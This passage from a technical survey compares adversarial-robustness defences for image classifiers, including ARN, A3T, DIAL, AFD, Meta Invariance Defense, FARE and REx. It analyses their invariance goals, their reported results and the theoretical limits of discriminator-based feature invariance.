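Zhang and colleagues' MNIST results contain a more consequential discrepancy. They list ARN's accuracy on clean digits as 91.79%, which is the original CIFAR-10 figure, whereas the original MNIST figure is 98.84%. With 91.79%, ARN averages 94.75% over clean images and twelve attacks, just behind the 94.77% they report for their own method. With 98.84%, ARN would average 95.30%, ahead of their method even if its average is corrected to the 95.09% that its listed results give.

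## How invariance to attack type differs from other kinds of invariance

ARN and the Meta Invariance Defense are both designed to learn attack-invariant features, but they train their encoders towards different goals, as do other defences described as "invariant". Depending on the defence, an attacker's changes to an image should leave unchanged the features as a whole, the features of each class, the features of each image, or only the classifier's error.

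### Definitions

Let $x$ be a clean image of class $y$, and let $x_k$ be the same image after an attack of type $k$, with $K$ types in all. Write $p_0$ for the distribution of the encoder's features over clean images and $p_k$ for their distribution under attack $k$. Invariance to attack type, the goal of ARN's confusion loss, means that

$$p_1 = p_2 = \dots = p_K.$$

The clean distribution $p_0$ does not appear in this condition. ARN's attack discriminator reads only the features of attacked images, and clean images enter the encoder's training only as the pictures that the decoder should rebuild. The alternatives are:

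- Invariance to being attacked: $p_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k$. Clean images as a group have the same features as attacked images as a group.
- Invariance within each class: $p_k(z \mid y) = p_0(z \mid y)$ for every attack and every class. Attacked cats have the same features as clean cats, and attacked dogs the same as clean dogs.
- Per-image agreement: $E(x_k) = E_0(x)$ for every attack and every image. The reference encoder $E_0$ may be $E$ itself or a frozen network trained on clean images.
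- Equal loss across attacks: the classifier's average loss $\ell_k$ is the same for every $k$, whatever the features look like.

Zhou and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, compare their aim to the way people recognise a face whatever its expression, even if they have never seen that expression before. The comparison is inexact because a neutral face counts as one of the expressions, while ARN's attack discriminator does not count a clean image as one of the attack types. The discriminator's loss does not push attacked images to resemble clean ones, so ARN relies on the reconstruction error to do this.

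These goals also differ in what they guarantee about a classifier's accuracy. A classifier applied to the features has the same error rate on clean and attacked images if features and labels have the same joint distribution in both groups. Invariance within each class guarantees this as long as each class makes up the same share of both groups, as it does when the defender attacks every image. Exact per-image agreement guarantees that accuracy on attacked images equals the reference network's accuracy on clean ones. Invariance to attack type and invariance to being attacked guarantee neither result, because neither depends on the labels. Both can hold even if attacked cats and dogs swap places in feature space.

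### Clean images against attacked ones

To make features invariant to whether an image was attacked, a defender trains the encoder against a discriminator that classifies features as clean or attacked. Invariance to attack type, unlike this invariance, allows the encoder to shift the features of all attacked images by the same amount. Such a shift would hide the type of attack but still put those images in a region that the classifier had never learned to handle.

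Conversely, features can hide whether an image was attacked but still reveal the type of attack. If the defender puts several attacks under the single label "attacked", only the mixture of their features has to match the clean features. PGD images could fill one half of the clean region and CW images the other half, so the features of an attacked image would reveal which attack was used. The following methods don't have this problem because they train on only one attack.

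In A3T, Erraqabi and colleagues attached the discriminator to the second hidden layer of a small MNIST classifier. They computed new FGSM images against the current network at every training step, whereas ARN trains on stored images. For attacked images $x'$ only, the encoder's loss also included the inverted-label loss $-\log D(E(x'))$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that the features came from a clean image.

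Their experiment separates the effect of the discriminator from that of ordinary adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Clean | FGSM, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.18 | 25.37 |
| With the discriminator only | 97.77 | 89.74 |
| Adversarial training only | 98.89 | 94.45 |
| Both (A3T) | 98.72 | 96.10 |

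The network trained with the discriminator alone was never given the correct class of an attacked digit, yet its accuracy under attack rose from 25% to 90%. Its losses did not penalize placing attacked 3s among the clean 8s, but it evidently rarely did so. This is probably because the features of a slightly altered 3 are still fairly close to those of other 3s early in the network, so moving them back among the other 3s is the smallest change that prevents the discriminator from identifying the attack.

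Labels helped more than the discriminator, but adding the discriminator to adversarial training still cut the error rate from 5.55% to 3.90%. However, the test used only FGSM, at a smaller budget than the 0.25 used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM with a large budget gave no protection against PGD, so A3T's results provide little evidence about stronger attacks.

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, applied the idea to larger networks and stronger attacks. Their method, DIAL, minimises

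$$\mathcal{L}_{clean} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rob} - r\,\mathcal{L}_{D},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{clean}$ is the classification loss on clean images and $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the loss of a discriminator that separates clean from attacked features. The minus sign comes from a gradient reversal layer, and the weight $r$ starts small and grows during training. The robust loss $\mathcal{L}_{rob}$ has two versions. DIAL-CE uses the cross-entropy on attacked images. DIAL-KL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the classifier's predictions for an attacked image and for its clean original.

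Without the discriminator, DIAL-KL is the same as TRADES, an established variant of adversarial training, so comparing the two shows what the discriminator adds. The table compares Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 using $L_\infty$ PGD with a budget of 0.031. Each was tested with attacks on the defended network itself, and the figures are the percentages of images classified correctly.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack ($L_\infty$) | $L_2$ PGD, budget 0.5 | $L_1$ PGD, budget 12 |
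|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.10 | 51.52 | 76.82 | 76.17 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 | 76.57 | 75.52 |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25 | 53.75 | 76.05 | 74.84 |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59 | 49.85 | 80.51 | 80.00 |

The discriminator improved on TRADES by 0.67 points under AutoAttack. This gain is small but probably real, because results varied by less than 0.2 points between runs. Adding the discriminator to a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training gave a gain of 0.61 points under AutoAttack.

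Levi and colleagues also present DIAL as better against attacks that it was not trained on. DIAL-CE does have the highest accuracy under $L_2$ and $L_1$ PGD, but it also starts from a higher accuracy on clean images. The $L_2$ attack lowers accuracy by 9.1 points for DIAL-CE and 9.2 for DIAL-KL, compared with 8.3 for adversarial training and 8.4 for TRADES. The pattern is the same under $L_1$ PGD, so the discriminator did not make either version less sensitive to a change of norm. DIAL's average lead of 4.7 points on images with ordinary defects such as blur and fog may also reflect higher clean accuracy, since it is close to DIAL-CE's lead on clean images.

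The higher clean accuracy is useful in itself, and some of it comes from the discriminator. When Levi and colleagues removed the discriminator from DIAL-CE, accuracy fell by 1.82 points on clean images and by 2.5 points under PGD. Most of the remaining gain in clean accuracy presumably comes from the loss term for clean images, which their plain adversarial training lacks.

Their evidence of invariance is weak because they compared only the means and standard deviations of five randomly chosen features. These statistics were nearly equal for clean and attacked images.

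Training an encoder against a discriminator is also useful outside classification. InvZW (2025) applies it to image watermarking, where the features that identify an image must stay stable when the image is altered.

### The same comparison within each class

The theory behind this kind of training explains why the class label matters. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, start from the domain-adaptation bound that also motivated Ganin and colleagues:

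$$\varepsilon_{att}(h) \leq \varepsilon_{clean}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p_0, p_1) + c.$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, clean images are the old domain, attacked images are the new one, and $d$ is the distance the discriminator estimates.

Bashivan and colleagues treat $c$, the error of the best single classifier for both domains, as a constant. This is correct as long as only the classifier changes, but $c$ also depends on the encoder. If the encoder places attacked cats among clean dogs and attacked dogs among clean cats, then $d$ is zero and $c$ is large. A discriminator that ignores class would not detect this. Levi and colleagues' bound for DIAL has a similar term, and applying it to learned features raises the same problem.

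*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* states its bound without class labels, but its method, AFD, uses a discriminator that receives the label along with the features. The discriminator therefore has to tell attacked cats from clean cats, and the encoder can't fool it by moving cats in among the dogs. For each batch of images, AFD performs three updates:

1. The encoder and classifier learn to classify the clean images.
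2. The discriminator learns to separate clean from attacked features, given the class.
3. The encoder changes the attacked features so that the discriminator takes them for clean ones.

AFD generates its attacked images by running PGD against the current network. It does not use them in the classification loss, so it resembles the discriminator-only version of A3T, but with a stronger attack and a discriminator that takes the class as input.

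The discriminator in *Push Stricter to Decide Better* (2021) predicts both the class and whether the image is clean, so it has 20 possible outputs for ten classes. The encoder is trained so that the discriminator predicts "clean, class $k$" for an attacked image of class $k$. Features that produce this output also identify the class, so the discriminator does part of the classification. In AFD, the discriminator receives the class as input and doesn't have to predict it from the features.

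Bashivan and colleagues trained two versions of AFD, one with the usual GAN loss and one with the Wasserstein GAN loss, which gives the encoder a useful gradient even when the discriminator classifies accurately. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. All attacks target the defended network.

| Method | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.92 | 40.07 | 40.27 | 36.14 |
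| TRADES | 81.94 | 53.30 | 40.24 | 43.48 |
| AFD, usual GAN loss | 86.82 | 44.35 | 50.93 | 34.46 |
| AFD, Wasserstein loss | 85.95 | 59.38 | 62.43 | 37.33 |

Under PGD and CW, the Wasserstein version is much more accurate than the other methods. Under AutoAttack, it is only about one point above adversarial training and six below TRADES. Its accuracy falls by 22 points between PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 10 for TRADES and 4 for adversarial training. PGD apparently missed many adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, so the AutoAttack results are the better guide to AFD's robustness.

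This also weakens AFD's results on unseen attacks. Bashivan and colleagues averaged accuracy over a range of budgets, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version scored 0.54 under $L_2$ PGD, compared with 0.20 for adversarial training and 0.22 for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, the three scores were practically the same, at 0.24, 0.22 and 0.25 respectively.

Bashivan and colleagues argue that AFD should transfer better than adversarial training. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks it finds, and worse attacks may exist, so it minimises a lower bound on the true error. They say that AFD minimises an upper bound. But an imperfect discriminator underestimates the distance in that bound, and it measures that distance only for the training attack. AFD therefore lowers a quantity that is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the error under any attack, seen or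 unseen.

The measurements give the argument some support. A discriminator trained only on PGD images produced distance estimates that closely tracked the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, for PGD and six other kinds of attack. Some of this correlation is expected, because the comparison included each attack at many strengths, and a stronger attack both moves the features further and causes more errors.

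Invariance within each class allows the encoder to discard everything except the class. If every cat, clean or attacked, gives the same features, the discriminator cannot tell whether or how an image was attacked, and the classifier can still be perfect. AFD seems to move partway toward this. Bashivan and colleagues found that 99% of the variation in the features lay in 6 independent directions on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 and 76 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Nine directions are just enough to place ten classes at equal distances from one another. Such a collapse does not hurt a classifier, but it would make ARN fail, because a decoder that received identical features for every cat could only produce the same image each time.

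### Each image against its own clean version

Per-image agreement rules out that collapse unless the reference encoder has already collapsed. It also rules out an encoder that gives one cat's image the features that belong to another cat's, which invariance within each class permits. Agreement is easy to check with the training data because every attacked image has a known clean original.

Requiring features to match a reference is stricter than the other goals, and this can do harm. When the reference is a frozen network, the encoder has to reproduce all of that network's features, including fragile ones that a small change to the image can flip. An encoder trained against a discriminator could stop using a fragile feature. In practice, though, the match is never exact, and a tiny leftover difference could still reveal the attack type if PGD always pushed a feature slightly up and CW always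 pushed it slightly down. A discriminator would penalize this difference even though it would barely change the distance between features.

The Meta Invariance Defense of Zhang and colleagues uses a frozen teacher, trained on clean images to classify them and to rebuild them with a decoder. A student encoder with the same structure receives attacked images and learns from three losses:

- Adversarial consistency is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's features for the clean image and the student's features for the attacked one.
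- Cyclic consistency passes the student's features through the teacher's decoder, encodes the resulting picture again with the teacher, and compares those features with the clean image's.
- Label consistency is the cross-entropy when the teacher's classifier reads the student's features.

The adversarial and cyclic losses compare each image with its original. The label loss trains the student to predict the correct class, so a defender needs class labels as well as pairs of images.

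The "meta" part of the name refers to how the method uses its pool of training attacks. At each step it sets one attack aside, computes the loss $J$ on the others and takes a trial step of size $\alpha$ with the student's weights $\theta$. It then measures the loss on the attack it set aside, using the trial weights, and updates the real student to lower both losses. If $x'$ stands for images under the other attacks and $x''$ for images under the one set aside, a first-order approximation gives

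$$J\big(x'',\, \theta - \alpha\nabla J(x',\theta)\big) \approx J(x'',\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla J(x'',\theta)\cdot\nabla J(x',\theta).$$

The last term rewards weights for which both gradients point the same way, so a step that helps against the known attacks also helps against the one set aside. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training suppresses parameters that are useful against only some attacks. The term constrains how the network learns but does not require its features to have the same distribution under different attacks.

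The rehearsal is also fairly easy. The pool contains clean images and four attacks: targeted and untargeted PGD, and targeted and untargeted MIM, a version of PGD that adds momentum from earlier steps to each new one. When untargeted PGD is set aside, the student can still train on untargeted MIM, which is closely related.

On CIFAR-10, the method averaged 59.25% over clean images and twelve attacks. Zhang and colleagues list 54.26% for adversarial training and 57.50% for ARN, though the doubts about their ARN results also apply to that last figure. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and without the decoder, the method averaged 63.64%, compared with 54.97% for adversarial training.

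On CIFAR-10, the student was far from fully agreeing with its teacher. It classified only 64.48% of clean images correctly, compared with the teacher's 82.89%, even though the pool included clean images.

The student also did better on images attacked with untargeted PGD, at 69.88%, than on clean ones, although an attack should not make an image easier to classify. This may be because Zhang and colleagues computed the attacks on the teacher and kept them fixed. Untargeted PGD uses the correct label to decide which way to push each pixel, so its noise contains clues to that label, and a student trained on such noise could learn to use them. An attack computed on the student would not leave the same clues, so these figures probably overstate how well the student would resist one.

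In their one direct comparison of feature matching with a discriminator, Bashivan and colleagues replaced AFD's discriminator on MNIST with a penalty on the difference between each image's features and those of its attacked version. Accuracy under attack reached only about 80%, compared with 97.68% under PGD for the Wasserstein version of AFD, and the robustness generalized poorly to stronger and unseen attacks. They conclude that forcing features to be similar may not give the same robustness as a discriminator. The result is weak evidence against per-image matching in general, because it covers only one penalty on one easy dataset.

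Current robust versions of CLIP use per-image agreement. CLIP is a widely used model that gives matching pictures and captions similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The FARE method searches for the change to an image that moves its embedding furthest, then trains the image encoder to keep that embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. It needs no class labels. Because the new embeddings stay close to the original ones, other systems built on CLIP can use the new encoder without retraining, which would not be true of an encoder trained only to fool a discriminator. LEAF, FARE's 2025 successor, applies embedding matching to CLIP's text encoder.

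### Equal loss across attacks

Ibrahim and colleagues put no condition on the features at all. Their defence uses risk extrapolation (REx), a method from domain generalisation that penalises differences in average loss between sets of training data. With $n$ such sets, or domains, and average losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the network minimises

$$\bar\ell + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\ell_k - \bar\ell)^2,$$

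where $\bar\ell$ is the mean of the losses and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each attack is one domain, and clean images are another.

A network can meet this goal of equal average loss across attacks even if its features reveal the attack type perfectly and it processes each type differently. The losses may also be equal but high, which is why the formula keeps the mean. But meeting the goal does prevent one attack from working much better than the rest, which is what an attacker most wants. Neither invariance to attack type nor invariance to being attacked guarantees this.

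The derivative of the formula with respect to one domain's loss shows how REx works:

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[1 + 2\beta(\ell_k - \bar\ell)\big].$$

This is the weight that training gives to domain $k$. A domain with a loss above the mean gets extra weight, and one with a loss below the mean gets less. If the loss is more than $1/(2\beta)$ below the mean, the weight is negative and training makes the network worse on that domain. With $\beta = 10$, this happens once the loss is more than 0.05 below the mean. Clean images normally have the lowest loss, so their weight is normally the first to become negative.

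For CIFAR-10, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images, $L_\infty$ PGD, DeepFool and CW together, and added the penalty once accuracy had levelled off or peaked. The table compares this model with one trained on the same mixture without the penalty and one trained on $L_\infty$ PGD alone. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly, and "seen" refers to the first two columns of results.

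| Attack at test time | Mixture | Mixture with REx | $L_\infty$ PGD alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seen) | 80.0 | 76.8 | 80.8 |
| $L_\infty$ PGD (seen) | 34.4 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| DeepFool (seen) | 64.4 | 67.1 | 69.0 |
| CW (seen) | 14.5 | 29.6 | 17.4 |
| $L_1$ PGD | 78.3 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
| $L_2$ PGD | 67.9 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
| AutoAttack ($L_\infty$) | 33.5 | 43.1 | 44.8 |
| Spatial transformation | 4.0 | 31.8 | 12.1 |
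| Union accuracy | 14.2 | 23.5 | 16.9 |

Union accuracy covers clean images and nine attacks, including harder settings of PGD and DeepFool but not spatial transformation. Ibrahim and colleagues report 23.5% with REx, compared with 16.9% for the best defence without it, which was training on $L_\infty$ PGD alone. The effect of the penalty itself is larger, because training on the same mixture without it scored 14.2%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.2 points.

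The penalty narrowed the gap between the easiest and hardest of the four training domains from 65.5 points to 47.2, which still left the attacks far from equal. Nearly all of the gain in union accuracy comes from the attacks that had been most damaging, especially CW. $L_1$ PGD, which was already weak, became slightly more effective.

With REx, accuracy under spatial transformation rose from 4.0% to 31.8%, which is surprising because training included nothing like that attack. Accuracy under an attack that changes colours rose from 24.5% to 63.5%. So a defence can improve against quite different unseen attacks without trying to hide the attack type. Ibrahim and colleagues had reasons to doubt that REx would work here, because it assumes fixed domains and the attacks change whenever the network does.

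The trade-off was steeper on MNIST, where union accuracy rose from 3.4% to 25.9% but accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.0% to 90.0%. REx helped less when Ibrahim and colleagues added it to MSD on CIFAR-10, raising union accuracy from 16.5% to 19.6%. MSD is a defence that merges PGD under three norms into a single attack. This produces only one domain, so they had to compute the penalty from the three separate attacks.

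The table compares the five goals. It lists the labels that the comparison itself needs, not counting any that a method uses to train its classifier.

| Goal | What training compares | Labels needed | Do clean images take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance to attack type (ARN) | Features under different attacks | Attack type | No, only as targets for the decoder |
| Invariance to being attacked (A3T, DIAL) | Clean features and attacked features | Clean or attacked | Yes |
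| Invariance within each class (AFD) | Clean and attacked features of the same class | Clean or attacked, and class | Yes |
| Per-image agreement (Meta Invariance Defense, FARE) | An attacked image's features and those of its original | None, but each attacked image needs its original | Yes, as the reference |
| Equal loss across attacks (REx) | Average loss under each attack | Attack type and class | Yes, as one more domain |

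## What a fooled discriminator shows about the attacks used in training

If features and correct labels have the same joint distribution under two attacks, every classifier that uses those features has the same average error under both. The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of features and label. An attack discriminator compares only the features, not their combinations with labels. The result also applies to ARN, because its decoder and the classifier that follows it together form one function of the encoder's features.

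### Equal error

Let $q_k(z, y)$ be the joint distribution under attack $k$, and let $\varepsilon_k(h)$ be the share of images that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. An error is an event, namely a pair $(z, y)$ for which $h(z) \neq y$, and identical distributions give every event the same probability. If the distributions are only close, then

$$|\varepsilon_1(h) - \varepsilon_2(h)| \leq \mathrm{TV}(q_1, q_2) = \max_A |q_1(A) - q_2(A)|.$$

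The total variation distance, TV, between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event $A$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The gap between the two error rates is the difference in probability for one particular event, so it cannot be larger than TV.

The errors are equal but not necessarily low. ARN's unprotected ResNet-110 misclassified every CIFAR-10 image under both targeted and untargeted PGD, so its errors were already equal.

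ARN's error rates differ even between the attacks it was trained on. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues measured error rates of 38.66% under untargeted PGD and 20.43% under targeted PGD. The joint distributions of features and labels must therefore differ by at least 0.18. Anyone who knows the correct labels could use this difference to guess the attack, answering "untargeted" whenever the classifier gets the restored image wrong and "targeted" otherwise. This rule is right for 38.66% of the untargeted images and 79.57% of the targeted ones, or 59.1% overall. ARN's attack discriminator may still have been at chance, because during training it received neither the labels nor the test images. On MNIST, where the two error rates nearly match, the same rule would be right only 50.3% of the time.

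A discriminator's loss can also be close to that of guessing when the distributions differ enough to matter. Suppose a yes-or-no feature equals 1 for 55% of PGD images and 45% of CW images. The best discriminator then has a loss of 0.688, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and noise in the training curve would hide the difference. But the total variation distance is 0.10, so error rates on the two attacks could still differ by ten percentage points.

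### Shared damage

Suppose each image belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$, a clean image has feature $y$, and the classifier predicts the class from the feature's sign. Two attacks both change the feature to $-0.5y$. If the classes are balanced, half of the features are 0.5 and half are −0.5 under either attack, so even the best possible discriminator can only guess which attack was used. The joint distributions of feature and class also match, so the equal-error result holds exactly. The classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one.

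Two real attacks on the same classifier may well push an image in similar directions, because both are designed to move it across the classifier's decision boundary. The confusion loss does not penalise the damage they have in common.

ARN's reconstruction loss is one way to correct the reversed sign. A decoder that passed the feature on unchanged would have a squared error of $(-0.5y - y)^2 = 2.25$ on every attacked image. Multiplying the feature by −2 reduces the error to zero and restores the correct sign. But this decoder would turn a clean image's feature into $-2y$, and the classifier would then get every clean image wrong. The training pairs therefore also need clean images as inputs, with the same images as targets. The formula in Zhou and colleagues' paper sums over attacked images only, although they mention clean images among the training data. In practice, ARN barely raises the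 error on clean images, so it does not reverse their features in this way.

Adding "clean" as one more type for the discriminator to recognise might not make the sign rule work on attacked images. In this example, the discriminator could distinguish clean features from attacked ones by their size, which is 1 for clean features and 0.5 for attacked ones. The encoder could remove that difference by stretching $-0.5y$ to $-y$. Attacked and clean images would then have the same feature distribution but with the classes exchanged, so the sign rule would still fail on every attacked image.

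### Class mixing

The same exchange can happen between two attacks. Suppose the feature equals the label $y$ under PGD and $-y$ under CW. With balanced classes, both attacks produce +1 and −1 equally often, so no discriminator, however large, can tell them apart from the feature alone. Whichever class a classifier assigns to +1 will be right under one attack and wrong under the other. Its error rates under the two attacks add up to 1, so its average accuracy is 50%. The two attacks have identical feature distributions, but their joint distributions of feature and label do not overlap.

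*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the encoder creates this problem. Inputs in the old domain are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 belong to class 1. Inputs in the new domain are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. A classifier that assigns everything between −1/2 and 3/2 to class 1 makes no mistakes in either domain. The encoder then adds 1 to every negative input and subtracts 1 from every positive one. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly, but class 1 is the upper half of the old domain and the lower half of the new one. For any classifier that uses these encoded features, the error rates in the two domains add up to 1, so training it to do well on the old domain makes it do badly on the new one.

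Giving the discriminator the class as an input, as AFD does, fixes this. In the PGD and CW example, a feature of +1 with class +1 occurs only under PGD, so the discriminator would identify every attack correctly. A reconstruction loss also penalises class mixing. A decoder that receives +1 has to rebuild +1 for some images and −1 for others, so its best output is 0, with a squared error of 1 on every image. If the image still contains enough information to undo the flip, an encoder can output $y$ under both attacks, which reduces the error to zero and fools the discriminator just as well.

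These repairs are usually unavailable in domain adaptation, but a defender who generates the attacks has the label and the clean original of every training image. ARN is therefore unlikely to mix the classes completely, though some mixing could remain among images that the decoder restores badly.

### When the classes are not equally common

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the errors. Applied to two attacks, it is

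$$\varepsilon_1(h) + \varepsilon_2(h) \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d(Y_1, Y_2) - d(Z_1, Z_2)\big)^2.$$

Here $Y_k$ and $Z_k$ are the labels and features under attack $k$, and $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence and lies between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. The bound holds when the label distributions differ at least as much as the feature distributions. If the features have the same distribution under both attacks, the classifier must predict each class at the same rate under both, so some predictions must be wrong if the true class shares differ.

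When a defender attacks every image in every way, $d(Y_1, Y_2) = 0$ and the bound gives no information, so the error can still be high. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the class shares are equal and the bound is 0, but the errors add up to 1.

Keeping only the successful attacks can give each attack a different mix of classes, and the bound then applies. Suppose a strong attack fools the classifier on all of 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, and a weak one fools it on 800 of the cats and 200 of the dogs. Cats then make up 50% of the strong attack's images and 80% of the weak attack's. With perfectly invariant features, a classifier must label the same share of each attack's images as cats, so its error rates on the two attacks add up to at least 0.30. The bound's formula gives only 0.037, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest.

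The possible harm from filtering out failed attacks depends on how often the attacks fail. If one attack always succeeds and another succeeds on a share $s$ of the images, filtering can make their class distributions differ by at most $1 - s$ in total variation. This bound is 0.35 for an attack that succeeds 65% of the time, the lower limit in the collection of Ambati and colleagues. It is zero for ARN's two PGD attacks, at least on the test images, because both fooled the unprotected classifier every time. A defender who uses weak attacks can keep the failures, or drop them and then rebalance the classes within each attack type.

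Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect by training encoders with gradient reversal on MNIST, USPS and SVHN, three digit datasets with different class shares. In four transfers between these datasets, accuracy on the new domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy on the old domain kept improving. Artificially unbalanced data gave similar results. This fits the theory, but class mixing could cause the same decline even if the class shares were equal. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) makes the stronger claim that such methods are "fundamentally flawed" whenever the label distributions differ.

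### A discriminator that is too weak

In the last example, the features reveal the attack type and the discriminator fails to find it. Let PGD produce features at −1 and +1 in equal numbers, and let CW produce only 0. A logistic discriminator gives PGD the probability

$$D(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wz + b)}}$$

and can adjust only $w$ and $b$. Raising $w$ makes it more confident about the PGD images at +1 but more wrong about those at −1, and cross-entropy punishes the mistake more than it rewards the success. With $w = 1$ and $b = 0$ the average loss is 0.753, compared with 0.693 for the uniform prediction at $w = b = 0$, which is the best it can do. The encoder's confusion loss is then also at its minimum. Yet a discriminator that sees $z^2$ makes no errors at all, since $z^2$ is 1 for PGD and 0 for CW.

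*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing a chosen attribute from features, proves the general version. If every group has the same average features, no linear predictor has a lower loss than the best constant one, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The theorem does not limit accuracy. In this example, the rule "PGD if $z$ is above 0.5" is right 75% of the time, because it correctly classifies half of the PGD images and all of the CW ones, but a logistic discriminator trained to minimise cross-entropy would not learn it.

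The difference that the discriminator misses can matter a great deal to a classifier. Suppose the feature equals the class $y$ under PGD but is always 0 under CW. The best classifier then makes no errors under PGD and is wrong half the time under CW, even though the discriminator is completely fooled. With a hidden layer, or with $z^2$ as an extra input, the discriminator could tell the two attacks apart. ARN's Gaussian penalty would also detect the difference, because the feature has variance 1 under PGD and 0 under CW.

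### Attributes that new classifiers recovered

A discriminator can miss information even when its architecture is adequate. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while using gradient reversal to hide the author's gender, age or race (inferred from location and wording). Each attribute had two equally common values, so guessing would score 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier to recover the attribute from its features.

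In the sentiment task, the discriminator predicted race with 49.0% accuracy after 50 rounds of training. The new classifier reached 56.0% with the same architecture and data. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy (%) for each task, with and without adversarial training.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Recovered without adversarial training | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
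| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The training removed some of the information in every case, but only a little for gender and age. Since the new classifier was no larger than the discriminator, the most likely explanation is that the discriminator did not keep up with the encoder as it changed.

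Strengthening the discriminator did not reliably help. Elazar and Goldberg tried up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, heavier weights on the adversarial loss, and several discriminators at once. Each change reduced the leak in some settings, but none worked in all of them. Using five discriminators lowered the recovery of race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training data, the larger discriminators left more information about race in the features than the original one.

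*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up co-written by Elazar, narrowed the conclusion. It repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the new classifiers on tweets by people who were not in the training data. Accuracy was still slightly above chance, at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs, reviews and social media posts, it mostly fell to about 50%, though the clearest exception, age in blogs, reached 55.1%. Much of the recovered signal was therefore specific to one sample of data. The follow-up did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found a stronger leak on unseen tweets (59.7%) than on the original ones.

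Athanasiou and colleagues found a smaller leak when they retrained TrustCLIP's adversary, which tries to rebuild the original picture from protected features. They scored it by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the rebuilt pixels are closer to the original. The adversary scored 13.58 decibels on unprotected features, 10.62 on protected ones, and 11.04 after retraining on the protected ones, so retraining recovered about a seventh of the loss. A different kind of adversary, a plain convolutional decoder, scored 14.40 on unprotected features and 13.77 on protected ones, a loss of 0.63. Athanasiou and colleagues count the decoder as another failed attack, and a measure of perceived similarity partly supports them. In pixel terms, however, the defence worked much better against the kind of adversary it had trained with.

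Two papers from 2026 still describe removal as unreliable. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* reports that adversarial removal is often incomplete, and that a suitable nonlinear classifier can partly recover attributes after other removal methods too. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, existing linear methods have guarantees only against linear classifiers, while existing nonlinear methods remove more but have no formal guarantees. None of these experiments hid attack types, so they show only that features can leak information even when the discriminator is fooled, and give little indication of how much ARN's features might leak.

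### Too much invariance

An encoder can also discard too much information. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways a classifier can fail. The familiar adversarial example changes the classifier's prediction without changing what the picture shows. An invariance-based adversarial example alters the picture itself, for instance turning a 3 into what people see as a 5, while the classifier still labels it "3".

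They made such examples on MNIST by taking a digit, finding the closest training digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and changing the original digit towards that one within a budget. Forty people then labelled the results. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically altered digits. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, the figure was 88%.

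One of the classifiers they tested had a proof that it would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any $L_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it treats the original label as the right answer even when the change has turned the digit into a different one.

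Robustness to ordinary attacks made this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on digits that had been altered within a budget of 0.3 and that people had relabelled. An undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did, though the sample was small. Networks trained with larger PGD budgets were more vulnerable. Adding rotations and shifts to training reduced the problem, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

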